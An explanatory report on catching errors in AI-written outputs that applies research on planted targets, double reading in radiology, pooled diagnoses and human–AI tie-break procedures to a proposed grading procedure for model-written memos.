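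*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tested whether planted targets also help people find the real ones. In one experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the displays contained a T. The students found more of the real Ts when the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, either spread through the session or grouped in the middle. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, so the students did not simply become more willing to report a T.

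In the next experiment, people looked for either a T or an O, and how much planting helped them find each letter depended on how often that letter appeared in the planted displays. Further tests suggested that planting works mainly by making targets seem more common, and that feedback alone does not explain the benefit. If this applies to text, planting invented citations in the material a grader checks would help the grader notice other invented citations but might do little for arithmetic errors.

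Other remedies have mostly failed. People still missed rare targets when an eye tracker showed them which areas they hadn't looked at, and when they saw each display in two halves, one after the other. Asking people which item most resembled the target, instead of whether there was one, eliminated the effect. But the misses returned when people then had to decide whether the item they had picked was a target. A company could ask graders to name the weakest step in every proof, but they would still have to decide whether that step was wrong.

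Planted errors take up little grading time once someone has written them. A grader who judges 40 outputs a day, one of them with a planted error, spends 2.5% of their working time on planted outputs and sees 81 planted errors in about 16 weeks. The company must remove the planted outputs before it trains a model on the grades or sends the work to a client.

### What a second reader adds

Two people can judge the same item and reject it if either finds an error. If each misses a share m of errors, and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

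m² + ρ × m × (1 − m)

Two graders who each miss 30% of errors will both miss 9% of them if their misses are independent (ρ = 0), and 19.5% if the correlation is 0.5. Using a second grader also raises the false alarm rate. If each grader wrongly flags 5% of sound outputs, at least one of them will wrongly flag 9.75% when their false alarms are independent and 7.4% when the correlation is 0.5.

Real readers' misses are correlated. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* (Geijer and Geijer, 2018) covered 46 studies outside screening, including three in which radiologists looked for lung nodules on CT scans. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published sensitivities, assuming that the readers were equally good and that a nodule counted as found if either reader found it.

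| Study of lung nodules | One reader | Two readers | Two readers if misses were independent | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wormanns, 2004 | 54% | 67% | 79% | 0.48 |
| Rubin, 2005 | 50% | 63% | 75% | 0.48 |
| Wormanns, 2005 | 64% | 79% | 87% | 0.35 |

Both Wormanns studies used nine patients with 457 nodules, apparently the same ones, so this is really evidence from two sets of scans.

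Part of the benefit of double reading comes from a lower threshold for flagging a problem, which one reader could adopt alone. In a study of breast MRI in the same review, a second reader raised sensitivity from 80% to 91% but lowered specificity from 88% to 81%. By the standard formulas, a single reader who flagged enough scans to raise as many false alarms would have reached a sensitivity of about 87%, so the second reader added about four points beyond the effect of a lower threshold. Similarly, the two graders whose errors correlate at 0.5 catch 80.5% of errors together, and one of them could catch about 76% alone with the same number of false alarms.

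Geijer and Geijer found that the share of reports with a significant discrepancy ranged from 0.4% to 22%, depending mainly on the setting. Many disagreements made little difference to patients. When a second radiologist reviewed 512 scans of injured patients, they disagreed with 30% of the original readings, but doctors changed the treatment of only 2.3% of patients.

Second readers who specialised in the relevant part of the body changed more reports. In five studies of abdominal imaging, mostly for cancer, discrepancy rates ranged from about 12% to 50%. But the specialist usually also set the reference standard, so every disagreement counted as the first reader's mistake. Geijer and Geijer still conclude that it may be more efficient to have specialists read the images in the first place. Double reading took up an estimated 20–25% of all working hours when Norwegian hospitals used it for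 a third of examinations.

The rule for settling disagreements also matters. In arbitration, a third reader sees the other two readers' disagreement and settles it. In pseudo-arbitration, the third reader judges the case without knowing about the disagreement and casts the deciding vote. Hessel and colleagues compared ways of combining the readings of eight radiologists and found that pseudo-arbitration worked best. It reduced errors by 37% but added 19% to the cost of each error-free reading.

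### A machine as the second reader

Software can serve as the second reader, but in one experiment it helped less than a second person did. AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD can't outpoint second human reader in chest radiography* reports on a 2014 experiment in which six radiologists and six trainees looked for lung nodules on 300 chest X-rays. One reader alone found 64% of the nodules on average. Adding detection software raised this to 68%, and adding a second person instead raised it to 73%, with specificity held within the same range.

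The software alone found 35% of the nodules at that specificity, fewer than the worst reader. Yet readers gained more from the software than from pairing with the weakest reader, and the best reader gained more from it than from the other readers. A partner's usefulness evidently depends on more than its accuracy. The software may have missed different nodules than the readers did.

Modern AI does much better. MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. The AI sent mammograms with a low or medium risk of cancer to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and helped the radiologists spot cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and a specificity of 98.5% in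 both groups. The AI reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*.

The gain in sensitivity does not prove that radiologists using AI missed fewer cancers. Sensitivity was the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total found at screening or in the interval afterwards. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women at screening with AI and 5.0 without it. The rates of interval cancers were closer, at 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without it, and this difference could be due to chance. Most of the gain therefore came from finding more cancers at screening, and some of the additional cancers might not have caused symptoms before the next round.

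In another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, the radiologists did not see the AI's verdict. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, any mammogram the AI scored above a set level went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. One radiologist plus the AI found about as many cancers as two radiologists (ratio 1.04, confidence interval 1.00 to 1.09). This trial is the closer match for a company that wants a grader and an automatic checker to judge independently.

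Neither trial shows how well an AI model would check its own work. A mammography system looks for tumours it did not create, but a language model could miss an error for the same reason that led it to make the error.

### Pooling several opinions

Larger groups can do better than pairs. In *Collective Intelligence Meets Medical Decision-Making*, Wolf, Krause and colleagues (2015) randomly grouped 101 radiologists and combined their recorded judgements of 182 mammograms. On average, one radiologist recalled 76% of the women with cancer and 34% of those without it. A group of five could recall 86% of the women with cancer with about as many false alarms as one radiologist. By requiring more votes for a recall, it could instead cut the false alarm rate to 23% and still recall about as many women with cancer as one radiologist. Groups of nine gained most of the benefit.

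Radiologists in these groups also tended to make the same mistakes. If five average radiologists erred independently, a simple majority vote would recall 91% of the women with cancer and only 21% of the others. That would improve both figures by more than the real groups could improve either one alone. Wolf and colleagues suggest saving time by having two radiologists read every mammogram and a larger group vote only when those two disagree.

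Groups also beat their best member in that study, but they don't always. A follow-up by Kurvers and colleagues used more than 20,000 diagnoses of breast and skin cancer by more than 140 doctors. Groups beat their best member only when the members were similarly accurate, according to the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses*. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* found the same for X-rays of the lower spine.

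The reason is easy to see with three people who err independently and decide by majority. Suppose the best has accuracy a and the other two each have accuracy b. The group beats its best member only if

b ÷ (1 − b) > √[a ÷ (1 − a)]

If the best of three graders is right 90% of the time, the other two must each be right more than 75% of the time for a majority vote to beat the best grader alone. The group reaches 92.8% if the other two are each right 80% of the time, but only 86.8% if they are each right 70% of the time, because they too often outvote the best grader when that person is right. A company that has measured its graders and found one far better than the rest should use that person alone. If it has no measurements, pooling is safer, because a group usually beats its average member.

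Pooling may also help where specialists are scarce. Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019), in *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, combined doctors' lists of possible diagnoses for written cases. Individuals were right 62.5% of the time and groups of nine were right 85.6% of the time. Groups of non-specialists did better than individual specialists on cases in the specialists' own field. But a majority vote on whether a proof is valid would overrule the only grader who spotted a flaw, whereas a combined list can include a diagnosis that only one doctor thought of.

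### Groups of people and models

Groups of people and models benefit when the two make different mistakes. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) combined physicians' diagnoses of 2,133 written cases with those of five language models. Four of the models beat the average physician, yet adding one physician to any of them improved the result. When a model left the right diagnosis off its list, an individual physician included it 30–38% of the time. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often than a physician and a model did.

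The newest of these models date from early 2024, and a physician may add less to a stronger one. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors using their usual resources scored 75%. Those who worked with an AI system scored higher, but the AI did at least as well on its own.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, tested a way to combine human and AI judgements. A person and an AI judge a case separately. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. On six sets of recorded decisions, including skin cancer diagnoses and geopolitical forecasts, this method was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and used 28–44% fewer human judgements.

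A follow-up, *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), compared the tie-break procedure with showing people the AI's answer and letting them decide. The tie-break procedure did better on all ten datasets, by 4.5 points overall. It needed a tie-breaker in 22–49% of cases.

But it was worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

| When the first person and the AI disagreed | Tie-breaker decides | Person sees the AI's answer and decides |
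|---|---|---|
| AI right: share that sided with it | 71% | 34% |
| AI wrong: share that rejected it | 47% | 80% |

The tie-break procedure did better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. When the AI was wrong, the procedure was about 12 points less accurate than letting people decide while seeing the AI's answer. People tend to keep their own answer, which helps when it is right, whereas a new person often makes the same mistake as the AI on a case that is hard for both.

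A company that uses graders to catch a model's errors should therefore choose carefully who settles disagreements. Berger and colleagues suggest using the most accurate people. When someone from the weakest third of participants had a tie-breaker from the strongest third, the result was 17 points more accurate than when that person decided alone with AI advice. These figures come from recombining old decisions, so they do not show how tie-breakers would behave if they knew that every case they saw was disputed.

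### A procedure for grading model outputs

Suppose a company has to grade 1,000 AI-written financial memos, of which 20 contain a serious error. The procedure below applies results from medicine and airport security to grading these memos, but no one has tested it as a whole.

The company should first sort the errors it cares about by how often ordinary graders miss them in a trial. Nearly everyone may notice a column that does not add up, so the cheapest competent grader or a spreadsheet check can catch it. Memos that could contain a kind of error almost all generalists miss should go straight to a specialist. The remaining steps are for errors that some people catch and others miss, such as an unrealistic discount rate.

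The company should then test candidates on planted errors of the same kinds, mixed with sound memos, and record false alarms as well as misses. The full 243-item test is practical for short answers, but at 20 minutes per memo it would take each candidate 81 hours. Putting several errors in each memo would save time but make candidates more likely to miss errors after finding one, an effect called satisfaction of search. The company might settle for 30 planted errors, which gives a margin of error of about 16 percentage points, and refine the estimate later with errors planted in live work.

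Graders who will work in pairs should see some of the same planted errors, so that the company can count how many both miss. A grader who misses 40% of errors can be a better partner than one who misses 30%, if the weaker grader's misses overlap less with the partner's. For example, if the partner misses 30% of errors, a pair with the weaker grader misses 12% when their misses are independent, while a pair with the stronger grader misses 19.5% when their misses have a correlation of 0.5.

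During live work, the two graders should record their judgements without seeing each other's verdict or an automatic checker's. A specialist then settles their disagreements. The table compares this with other arrangements. Each generalist misses 30% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of sound memos. A specialist reading everything would catch 90% of errors with the same false alarm rate. On disputed memos, which are probably harder, the specialist confirms 80% of the real errors and wrongly upholds 20% of the false alarms. A specialist's reading costs five times as much as a generalist's.

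| Arrangement, per 1,000 memos with 20 errors | Errors caught | False alarms | Cost in generalist readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One generalist | 14 | 49 | 1,000 |
| Two generalists, either can reject, independent | 18.2 | 96 | 2,000 |
| Two generalists, either can reject, correlation 0.5 | 16.1 | 72 | 2,000 |
| The same correlated pair, specialist settles disagreements | 15.3 | 35 | about 2,250 |
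| One specialist reads everything | 18 | 49 | 5,000 |

In this example, the specialist who settles disagreements mainly removes false alarms. The two correlated graders both approve about four of the 20 errors, so those memos never reach the specialist. If a missed error is much more harmful than a false alarm, it may be better to reject every memo that either grader flags, or to pay a specialist to read every memo.

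Finding the remaining errors by randomly checking approved memos would take a lot of specialist time. The two generalists jointly approve about 912 memos, and a specialist would have to read about 230 of them to find one error. Planting errors is a quicker way to measure how often both generalists miss the same error, but only a random check can find a kind of error nobody thought to plant.

This mainly saves specialists' time. A specialist who settles disagreements reads about 51 memos instead of 1,000, and so can cover nearly 20 times as much work. An automatic checker could replace one of the generalists and save still more, if tests on planted errors show that it misses different errors than the other generalist does.

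### Whether non-experts are worth paying

For some tasks, the cheapest human graders may add nothing to an automatic one. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared GPT-4.1 with non-expert graders. Three administrative assistants scored 141 school essays, and three research assistants with little training in biology scored 48 answers to specialist biology questions. GPT-4.1 received the same rubrics in a single prompt.

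The researchers measured how far each score was from the experts' score, as a percentage of the scale. On the essays, the non-experts were off by about 16% on average, and GPT-4.1's error was 3 percentage points lower after adjusting for differences between graders. On the biology answers, its error was 1.5 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers roughly estimated that GPT-4.1 cost less than a thousandth as much as the non-experts.

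Three people per task is a very small sample, and the researchers call the comparison preliminary. They also compared GPT-4.1 with people's individual scores. Averaging the three scores for each biology answer might have brought the result closer to the experts' scores. Average error also doesn't show which mistakes a grader missed. Two graders can be equally far from the experts' scores even if only one noticed a dangerous mistake. A company should still test its non-expert graders against an automatic one before paying for them. If they are no more accurate and tend to miss the same errors, the company would do better to spend the money on specialists.

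### When planted errors go out of date

The most serious practical objection to this procedure is that planted errors become outdated. By the time a grader has encountered 81 of them in live work, the company may have replaced the model with one that no longer makes those mistakes. The experiments with Ts and Os suggest that graders would then be practising on the wrong targets. Their scores would also be too high, since the old errors are probably easier to spot than those of a stronger model.

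The company can replace part of the collection with each new model. Errors that specialists confirm while settling disagreements are a good source, because the current model made them. But at least one generalist caught each of those errors, so they will be easier to catch than average. Specialists should therefore also write some subtle errors into the new model's outputs, and the company should add any errors found only after both graders have approved the work.

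The company should also keep some of the old errors and give them to graders who haven't seen them. If graders still miss 30% of the old errors but 50% of the new ones, the new errors are harder to spot. If they miss more of both, the graders may have become less careful. If a specialist needs half an hour to write a convincing error, a new set of 81 takes about 40 hours. But the company can use the same set to test every grader.
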